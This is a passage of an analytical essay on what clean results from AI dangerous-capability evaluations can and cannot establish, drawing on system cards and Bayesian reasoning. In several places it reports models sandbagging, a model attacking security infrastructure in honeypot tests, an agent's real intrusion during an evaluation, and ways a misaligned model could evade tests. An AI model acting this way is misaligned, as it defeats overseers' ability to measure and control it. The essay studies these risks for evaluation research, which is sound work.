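# What safety evaluations can conclude about capabilities they never tested

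## What a capability test observes and what it leaves untested

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before release, mainly to look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm if someone used them, such as designing a new pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. An evaluation has a clean result when it does not find the capability. Researchers disagree about how far a clean result shows that the model is safe in that respect. Some hold that tests can show only what a model is able to do. Others think a clean result counts as evidence in proportion to how likely the test was to catch the capability if the model had it. Still others start from the harm and ask what it would require and whether the model lacks some necessary part.

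OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the models Sol, Terra and Luna in July, contains a typical case. OpenAI grades its models against two thresholds in biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI treated all three models as High. To decide whether any should be treated as Critical, it used red-teaming (attempts by testers to draw harmful behaviour out of a model), outside evaluators and three evaluations of its own. No model scored above the level OpenAI had set as indicative of Critical on any of those three evaluations, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat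 any of them as Critical.

That conclusion is about what an expert could achieve with the model's help. The three evaluations measured something much narrower, and inferring the conclusion from their results takes several steps.

### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario that specifies who would cause the harm, how they would do it, and where they would get stuck without help. For the Critical level, OpenAI hypothesized that designing novel pathogens is an important bottleneck. If experts get stuck somewhere else, such as in producing or testing what they have designed, a test of design skill can't determine whether a model would enable them to cause the harm.

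Evaluators can't responsibly test whether a model can design a pathogen by building what it designs, so they use a proxy, a safer or easier task that they hope draws on the same ability. In one of OpenAI's three tests, the model received 5,000 labelled variants of the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapists use as a carrier, and predicted how well 1,000 further variants would package. In another, it had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to its target, when all five looked promising in structure predictions. The third had 550 tasks in which the model competed with Ledidi, a free design program, to design DNA sequences that attract particular gene-regulating proteins. OpenAI claimed only that each skill "may be a proxy for some dual-use biological design capabilities".

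The hedging seems right. OpenAI files the shell test and the binding test under protein design, but they require the model to predict and to discriminate, respectively, and not to design a protein. More direct tests are possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that its later GPT-6 models design new proteins using only reasoning and code, and that proteins based on those designs showed evidence of binding across five targets in laboratory tests. Those are different models, so the report does not show that the July result was mistaken.

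A test result also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to try to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. In the original evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. When another team gave it new scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. OpenAI described its own evaluations as a lower bound, since other prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more than its testers saw.

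Elicitation must also separate what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, from alignment evaluations, which examine under what circumstances it would try. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, adds that whether a capability results in harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output.

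The distinction affects scoring because a refusal reflects propensity, and an evaluator who marks it as a failure will understate capability. On OpenAI's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as questions it could have answered. The threshold for concern was 80%, so the same answers fell below or above it depending on the scoring rule. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 by the second method, which accounts for open refusals but does not catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong or weak answers.

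A score becomes a pass or fail result only when someone sets a threshold. On the AAV task, Sol's ranking of the variants had a correlation of 0.529 with the measured ranking. OpenAI's threshold was 0.600, which it called preliminary and based on expert guidance, and a simple baseline built on an existing protein model scored 0.288. For the other two tests, OpenAI surveyed 20 independent experts, added the judgement of its own specialists, and set thresholds of 30% for the binding task and a 90% win rate over Ledidi for the DNA task. All three thresholds are informed guesses about where danger begins. Reporting only whether a model scored above or below a threshold also leaves out evidence, such as the fact that Sol's 0.529 is much closer to the threshold than to the baseline.

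Some developers rely less on numerical thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1, which concerns the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, rather than CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic's stated reason is that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. When Anthropic later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 as well, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it. OpenAI's thresholds address that complaint, even if one disagrees with the particular values.

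The remaining step is to extrapolate from the score to real use. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, expressed a similar reservation after Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. It cautioned that its simulated networks are materially simpler and smaller than real ones. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that results from several independent benchmark suites had nonetheless pointed to the ability behind a real intrusion that July, which Sol carried out with a more capable unreleased model.

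Evaluators who test the same model can reach different conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed very little progress over its predecessor, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements and two leading experts found the model weak overall at thinking up threats. Each used different tasks, and it is hard to say which tasks most closely resemble those involved in causing harm.

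### How a capability escapes testing

Evaluators sometimes leave out a capability they know about. OpenAI groups biological and chemical risk in one category, but all seven evaluations it lists there are biological. It uses them as indicators for the whole category because, it says, biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a sensible reason to test biology first, but it isn't evidence about chemical capabilities. In cybersecurity, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in a benchmark called CVE-Bench because it had trouble porting the rest to its infrastructure. It also tested only Sol for Critical cyber capability and extended the negative result to Terra and Luna. That inference has some support, since the two smaller models did worse than Sol on related tests.

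In other cases evaluators do test for the capability, but they use a loose proxy or elicitation too weak to bring it out. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% is an example. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, gives another. GPT-4 at first appeared unable to control Minecraft, but did so effectively once researchers found suitable scaffolding. A model can fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the test is defective, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

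Tests also miss capabilities that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also learned from genomic data and spots biological threats that human experts miss. No threat scenario would include such a threat, so no proxy task would test for it. OpenAI has tried to address this problem with EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reasoning that open-ended creativity could lead to "threat-relevant avenues of research that are hard to anticipate". The test is a proxy for some unforeseen capabilities, but its tasks span five areas that OpenAI picked, from enzyme function to the interaction of viruses with bacteria, and an unforeseen ability in another field could easily not affect the score.

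These cases call for different remedies. An evaluator can readily run a skipped test, and can improve a poor proxy with money and effort, but cannot yet test for a capability that nobody has conceived of.

### What a clean result is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how much each of these gaps costs. Suppose that before any testing the evaluators think it 20% likely that a model has some dangerous capability. The odds that it does are then 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one works in odds:

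odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it. Suppose a test has a detection power of 0.9, meaning that it reveals the capability in 90% of cases where it is present, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then has a probability of 0.1 for a capable model and 1 for an incapable one, so its likelihood ratio is 0.1. This lowers the odds of 1 to 4 that the model has the capability to 1 to 40, which is a probability of 1 in 41, or about 2.4%.

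Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 have the capability, and the test detects it in 180 of them. The other 20 get a clean result, as do all 800 models without the capability, so 20 of the 820 clean results, again about 2.4%, belong to capable models.

A test that nobody ran leaves the probability at 20%. The lack of a result is equally likely whether the model is capable or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

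A proxy falls in between. Suppose the test detects the proxy skill with power 0.9, but only 60% of models with the dangerous capability have that skill, and the rest could cause the harm another way. The chance of catching a capable model is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises to 0.46. Even if there are still no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the dangerous capability only to about 10%. The test detects its target as well as before, so the loss comes entirely from the link between the proxy and the danger. Nobody can do this calculation for a capability that no one has conceived of, because there is no specific hypothesis to assign the numbers to.

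People who distrust clean results often appeal to the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a general rule this is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gave a short proof in a post that the economics site Econlib excerpted. Let H be the hypothesis that the model has the capability and E the event that the test reveals it. The probability of H before the test is an average of its two possible values afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

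P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

If seeing E would raise the probability of H, then failing to see E must lower it, because the probability before the test is the weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. In the running example, the test reveals the capability 18% of the time, which raises its probability to 100%, and comes up clean 82% of the time, which lowers it to 2.4%. The weighted average is 20%, the probability before the test. Anyone who would have counted the model's success as evidence of danger must therefore count its failure as some evidence of safety.

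The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the test's detection power, and the slogan is nearly right when that power is low. With a detection power of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.9, and the probability falls from 20% to a little over 18%. Yudkowsky gives the example of fossils, which form so rarely that a missing one is only weak evidence that the animal never existed. Similarly, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) observes that in tests for rare harmful outputs, a clean result can be almost as probable for a harmful system as for a harmless one. As CeSIA correctly states, a success can definitively confirm a capability, but a failure cannot conclusively prove its absence. A failure can still be strong evidence of absence, as when a detection power of 0.9 lowers the probability from 20% to 2.4%.

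The slogan is most useful as a warning against confusing looking and finding nothing with not looking. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on auditing content moderation, proposes that evaluations report one of three outcomes, a finding, no finding or "uninformative", and that auditors define what counts as uninformative before they extract any data. The proposal applies easily to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Readers learn more from a table that leaves the cell for chemistry blank than from a single verdict on a combined category.

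A missing result tells us nothing about a capability only if the reason it is missing has nothing to do with the model. The six CVE-Bench challenges missing from OpenAI's results seem to meet that condition, since they were missing because of infrastructure problems. But suppose a developer were twice as likely to skip a test when its model had the capability than when it didn't, perhaps because early trials had looked bad. The missing result would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, and a reader who had put the probability of the capability at 20% should raise it to 33%.

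## The view that tests show only what a model can do

Some researchers doubt that better testing would close most of these gaps. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue for this view in detail. They say evaluations can set a lower bound on capability, a level of ability that the model certainly has. But they say evaluations that judge capability from observed behaviour cannot set an upper bound, a level that the model certainly does not exceed. A developer who releases a model because tests found no dangerous capabilities is relying on an upper bound.

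### One success and many failures

Much of the argument turns on the logic of the word "can". Suppose that a model can do a task X if there is some way of using it, some combination of prompt, tools and further training, with which it does X. Let E be the set of all such ways. Then:

the model can do X if, for at least one e in E, it does X under e

the model cannot do X if, for every e in E, it fails at X under e

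One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but each failure rules out only one way of getting the model to do it. To conclude that the model can't do the task, evaluators must either try every way or have grounds for thinking that the ways they tried are as good as the rest. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators have no such grounds, because there is no principled method for telling whether they have elicited a model's best performance.

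*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point by separating having a capability from displaying it. But it also cites a definition under which a system has a capability only if it would *reliably* succeed when it tried. By that standard, one lucky success proves less than Barnett and Thiergart suggest. A success can also be spurious, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that a model with web access may look up an answer that the evaluators wanted it to work out. An evaluator can inspect a success for this kind of cheating, but inspecting a failure can't show that no other attempt would have worked, even if it reveals that something went wrong.

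The same system card contains an example of an uninformative failure. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, was testing ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and operates a computer, on laboratory questions. During the testing, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. On the questions it answered this way, it scored below o3, an older model. The testers noticed the change, so they didn't have to take the low scores at face value, as they might have with a subtler fault.

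The set E is also very large. CeSIA reports that trivial formatting changes to a prompt's worked examples have altered performance by up to 76%, and that relabelling answers from (A) to (1), or adding a space, can move accuracy by around 5 percentage points. Evaluators must also choose the tools, the number of attempts, the running time and any further training. Six choices with ten options each make a million configurations, and a thousand trials would cover 0.1% of them. Trials also take a lot of work. In one evaluation of AI research skills, the human comparison group alone spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks.

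The large number of possible configurations supports this argument only if those that reveal the capability are rare, or hard to find without insight. If one in a hundred revealed it, a thousand random trials would almost certainly find one. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows supports the idea that such configurations are hard to find, since it took a specialist team to build the scaffolding, about two months after the original benchmark appeared. Barnett and Thiergart add that even where scores have not jumped, they often rise steadily as people find better ways to run the same model.

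Users can also supply skills a model lacks, because language models can learn from material in the prompt (in-context learning). CeSIA describes how Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini a grammar and a dictionary of Kalamang, a New Guinea language with about 100 speakers. Gemini could then translate from Kalamang, though its training data very probably didn't include the language. A test without the books would have missed this ability. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task could also get what it lacks from its prompt.

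*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after release. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. This example shows a failure to refuse rather than a hidden ability, but it also shows that testers can overlook simple prompts.

### Why misuse may be easier to assess than autonomy

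Evaluators who care only about misuse need to know what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could do. If A is the set of methods open to attackers, the evaluators have to match or outdo everything in A, which is much smaller than E. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. If evaluators are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses and find none, they can reasonably assume the model does not add to the risk of misuse.

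This condition is hard to meet because evaluators need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent for this purpose. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or someone steals them. A test result that shows no misuse risk therefore depends partly on computer security, which the evaluation did not test.

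It also depends on who the attackers are. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state, and they can't easily measure the gap because states keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart think this gap matters less while models remain below human level, since a well-funded state may find it easier to act directly than to get help from a model. The gap matters more once a model offers something new or makes attacks easy to automate. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of late 2024 would overlook important threats or elicit too little from models. That judgement is empirical, so better testing could overturn it.

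Autonomous risk is the risk that a model causes harm while acting on its own. There is no attacker for evaluators to outdo, so what matters is what the model could achieve by its own methods. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might use its abilities far better than evaluators can elicit them. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Further training can sometimes reveal a concealed skill, but trainers need examples of the right answers, which they don't have for a type of attack that no human has discovered. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal version of this worry, in which a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability.

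Another difficulty is measuring propensity, or what a model would do unprompted. Autonomous harm depends on propensity, whereas in misuse a person supplies the intention. Barnett and Thiergart say that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring it. Some researchers use honeypots, staged situations in which a model seems able to cause harm unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart reply that a honeypot can expose misalignment but can't provide robust evidence of alignment, because a sophisticated model might recognise the test.

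In a test of this kind, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. On Barnett and Thiergart's reasoning, the 56% result establishes that Sol will sometimes attempt such attacks, but the zero is much weaker evidence that Astra won't. It is still some evidence, because the same test detected the behaviour in Sol, but Astra is more capable and may be better at recognising a honeypot.

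Testing before release can also come too late. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a powerful misaligned model could do damage during training or internal use. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were running a hacking evaluation.

Developers who want earlier warning look for precursors, easier abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If the precursor is absent, they assume they can safely train a somewhat larger model. Barnett and Thiergart think this assumption is unjustified. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that a model gains both between one test and the next. Or both may appear together, for example because a better elicitation method improves both.

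### The burden of proof

Barnett and Thiergart think developers should keep running evaluations, because test results give governments and companies a shared reference point and a worrying result can justify action. But they object to making evaluations the only trigger for precautions or the main basis of policy, since a clean result would then count as permission to proceed.

Others conclude from this that developers should have to show that their systems are safe. *Taking control* (2023) argues that company policies built on dangerous-capability tests "reverse the burden of proof", because development continues until somebody demonstrates a danger. It proposes prohibiting development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have regulators set the acceptable level of risk and developers show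 that they stay below it, drawing on practice in fields such as nuclear safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts the responsibility on developers.

The idea appears in proposed legislation and in recommendations for companies. *Safety Cases* (2024) quotes a California bill under which developers should provide a "positive safety determination" that rules out hazardous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the milder recommendation that developers commit to withholding future models until a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has passed an internal review.

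On this approach, when evaluators look for a capability and find nothing, the burden of proof stays with the developer, not its critics. The developer still has to explain why the evaluators would have found the capability if the model had it, or why the model would be safe even with it.

The lower-bound argument can't justify this rule by itself. It implies that a clean result leaves the question open, but not that developers should act as though the answer were yes. For that one needs a premise about costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, H the expected harm if it does and the developer releases it unprotected, and C the cost of safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when

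p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

If the harm would be a thousand times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a probability above one in a thousand is enough to justify them. Supporters of the rule usually have catastrophes in mind, for which H is very large. But the rule leaves out the differences between safeguards, which matter under the same inequality. Extra monitoring is much less of a burden than giving up a useful model, so an uncertainty that justifies monitoring may not justify giving up the model.

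A more awkward problem is that perhaps nobody can meet the burden. *Taking control* concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Barnett and Thiergart write that they "do not have an adequate answer" to the question of what should replace evaluations. If no developer can meet the burden, it amounts to a ban, and people who favour it should defend it as a ban.

Barnett and Thiergart settle for more modest proposals. They want outside auditors to have the same access to models as the developer, and layered defences against theft and against escape by the model itself. They also want developers to set red lines well below the level that would suffice if tests were reliable, and to halt if they cross one until they can make a principled case for safety. They expect that a developer who crosses a line will be tempted to dismiss the result because the science of evaluation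 is immature. Weak elicitation would not justify this, because it is a reason to distrust only a model's failures.

Developers have begun to accept the burden. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. But these decisions are voluntary, and each company still largely judges for itself when it has shown enough.

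### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

The precautionary decisions that best fit the lower-bound view began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter protections against theft and misuse than Anthropic had used for any earlier model. Anthropic required these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and adopted it "as a precautionary measure". Some outside red-teamers had also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently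 from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic's policy places the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the higher standard applies to models that reach the thresholds, "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". Yet Anthropic evidently believed that tests could establish such a distance, since it judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold and ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. Someone who holds strictly that tests give only lower bounds would ask how evaluations that could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4 could rule out ASL-4. Presumably, Opus 4 fell further short of the ASL-4 threshold, and the further a model falls short, the less likely it is that better elicitation would make up the difference. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on a rough upper bound on what the model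 can do.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The practical difference is that the second classification is provisional. Anthropic continued to test Opus 4 and said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

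OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry while stating that "we do not have definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about repairing laboratory protocols, and outside experts thought its errors could set back a semi-experienced user by months. But it also answered 4 of 10 questions that required an exhaustive search of the biology literature, where o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI was cautious because its previous models were already close to High, and because improvements that look minor one at a time can together bring a model to that level. It repeated the "definitive evidence" wording for gpt-5-thinking that August. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and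 biological threats, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that new technologies require.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI was treating the coding model as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". The card explains the reasoning more fully than the earlier documents do. OpenAI had studied past incidents of severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It assigned each skill a benchmark with a "canary" threshold, a score meant to give early warning. It described excelling on all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so falling short on any one would rule High out, but passing all three would not confirm it.

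GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's benchmark for that skill, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI acted cautiously when a model passed, but it also accepted a near miss as enough reason not to treat the earlier model as High. Barnett and Thiergart's argument applies directly to that second step, because a slightly better scaffold might have raised the earlier model's score by three points.

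The most serious case came that summer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that after several days of tests and expert assessments of Astra, the company had concluded that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". To count as Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

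On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploit development, but OpenAI feared that it had seen the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These successes showed that Astra had at least the level of capability that OpenAI had been unable to rule out 25 days earlier. The precaution had allowed time for stronger safeguards. One confirmed case doesn't show how often such suspicions are correct, and the launch documents for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex did not settle whether they were correct for those models.

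### Objections and replies

Taken strictly, the lower-bound argument would invalidate most negative findings in science, because few of them rest on an exhaustive search. A chemist concludes that a well has no arsenic after testing a few samples, and a doctor declares a patient free of a disease without examining every cell.

Barnett and Thiergart can reply that their claim is narrower than the slogan that tests show only what a model can do. They write that a failure to elicit a capability does not "on its own" provide strong evidence of its absence. They accept statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, and they accept a negative conclusion about misuse if evaluators surpass attackers. They can also point out that a chemist can add a known quantity of arsenic to a sample and check that the test detects it. Evaluators seldom have a model that is known to have the dangerous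 capability but does not readily display it, so they have little to calibrate their methods against.

That reply preserves the argument only in a weaker form. If calibration makes the chemist's finding credible, a well-calibrated evaluation would be credible too. It would fail to prove an upper bound only in the sense that no measurement proves anything. The claim that evaluations provide no strong evidence of absence is about the current quality of elicitation, and evaluators would have to establish it case by case.

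Another problem is that if E includes unlimited further training, nearly any model can do nearly anything, because a developer could in effect train a new model on top of the old one. No test could set an upper bound on capability in that sense, but people deciding whether to release a model don't need one. They need to know what a particular group could get the model to do with a particular budget. Barnett and Thiergart already allow this narrower question for misuse. The argument applies fully only to autonomous risk, where no one can specify the budget or the methods.

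The second objection, which concerns the precautionary decisions, is that uncertainty about a capability is not evidence that it exists. People don't put safeguards on pocket calculators, even though nobody can strictly rule out that one conceals a dangerous function. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take catastrophic scenarios seriously in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but warn that such possibilities "should not be confused with established forecasts".

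People do confuse a precautionary classification with a demonstrated capability. On the day OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). The system card had not claimed that. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, an outside firm that tested the model, describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" and reports that the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, one of the benchmarks the firm used. A reader who saw only Altman's statement would have overestimated what the model could do.

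Defenders of the practice answer that developers can decide to take a precaution without concluding that the model has the capability. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) said of ChatGPT agent that "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". By the inequality above, he is right provided that p is not negligible, so someone can consistently guard against a capability they think improbable.

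The proviso means that "cannot rule out" should never be the whole reason for a safeguard. In all four cases the developer had positive grounds for concern: a marked improvement over an earlier model, a series of small gains, three passed thresholds, or several days of alarming results. These grounds raised p for a specific capability, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic put safeguards on these models and not on every model whose limits they could not prove. The safeguards also had drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer networks, and Anthropic expected its filters to block some harmless requests. Developers who took precautions against every conceivable capability would face such drawbacks everywhere and have no way to decide which safeguards to build first.

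## The view that a clean result counts in proportion to the test's power to detect

A developer who weighs safeguards against the probability that a model is dangerous needs to know how much a clean result should lower that probability. Researchers who take a statistical approach think evaluators can often work this out before they run the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs does so for safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. She accepts most criticisms of these benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that they are nearly worthless. She compares them to drug trials. Early drug regulators took a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Later regulators still relied on trials but required enough statistical power to support the safety claim.

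### What a run of clean trials is worth

Suppose evaluators run the same procedure n times, and each run is independent of the others. Let q1 be the probability that a run elicits harm if the model is dangerous, and q0 the probability if the model is acceptable. The value of q0 need not be zero, because an acceptable model may occasionally produce a harmful output or set off a false alarm. A single run comes up clean with probability 1 − q1 for a dangerous model and 1 − q0 for an acceptable one. Independent probabilities multiply, so the likelihood ratio of n clean runs is

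likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

The earlier example of a test with a detection power of 0.9 and no false alarms is the case where n = 1, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.

Kaur mostly applies the formula to harmful answers, where both rates are small. In one of her examples, a dangerous model answers harmfully 1 time in 1,000 and an acceptable one 1 time in 2,000. Evaluators send 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and get no harmful answers. The ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that only to 16%. The evidence is weak because even the dangerous model would get a clean result 59% of the time.

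The same benchmark is much more informative about more common harms. If the dangerous model answers harmfully 1% of the time and the acceptable model does so half as often, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the tested model is dangerous, and 458 cut them tenfold. A clean result on all 520 would lower the probability of danger from 20% to under 2%. Kaur gives the following figures for other rates, always comparing a dangerous model with one that does harm half as often.

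| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean trials that halve the odds | Clean trials that cut them tenfold | Clean trials that cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

She uses half the rate because, she says, a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. If an acceptable model never did the harmful thing, about half as many trials would be enough.

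Many audits run each task only once. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examines agents, which are models that act through software tools, on 20 tasks that sometimes led them to cause damage. No task led to damage on every run, so an auditor who tries each task once can easily miss the problem. If a task goes wrong in one run out of five, a single run has a detection power of 0.2, while ten runs have a power of 0.89. The smallest model caused damage at least once on seven tasks, and the four most capable models did so on one task each. The remaining damage was no easier to find, so a cleaner record on a single pass doesn't mean the audit has become more reliable.

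### Harms too rare for any benchmark

Every evaluator has some largest number of trials, N, that time and money allow. Kaur turns the formula around to find the lowest harm rate at which a clean result on N trials would still be worth having:

lowest rate ≈ ln(1/τ) / (N × (1 − r))

Here τ is the likelihood ratio the evaluators want to reach, and r is the acceptable model's harm rate as a fraction of the dangerous model's. With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and the aim of halving the odds that the model is dangerous, the lowest rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the dangerous model does harm less often than that, 100,000 clean trials won't even halve those odds.

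Kaur does not claim that biological or nuclear harms are this rare, because nobody has good measurements of how often they occur. She concludes only that if a harm does lie below the boundary, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

Evaluators can sometimes detect a harm they would otherwise miss by making the test more sensitive. A scorer who flags borderline answers will record more harmful ones, but this helps only if the extra flags fall mainly on dangerous models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a different method, which can use prompts that never produced a failure. It estimates the probability that each test prompt would elicit the behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen when users send far more prompts. The forecast relies on the test prompts being representative of future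 prompts, and the paper suggests drawing them from past usage or small beta tests. That seems reasonable for accidents in ordinary use, but less so for an attacker trying something no earlier user has done.

### Why attack success is a poor measure

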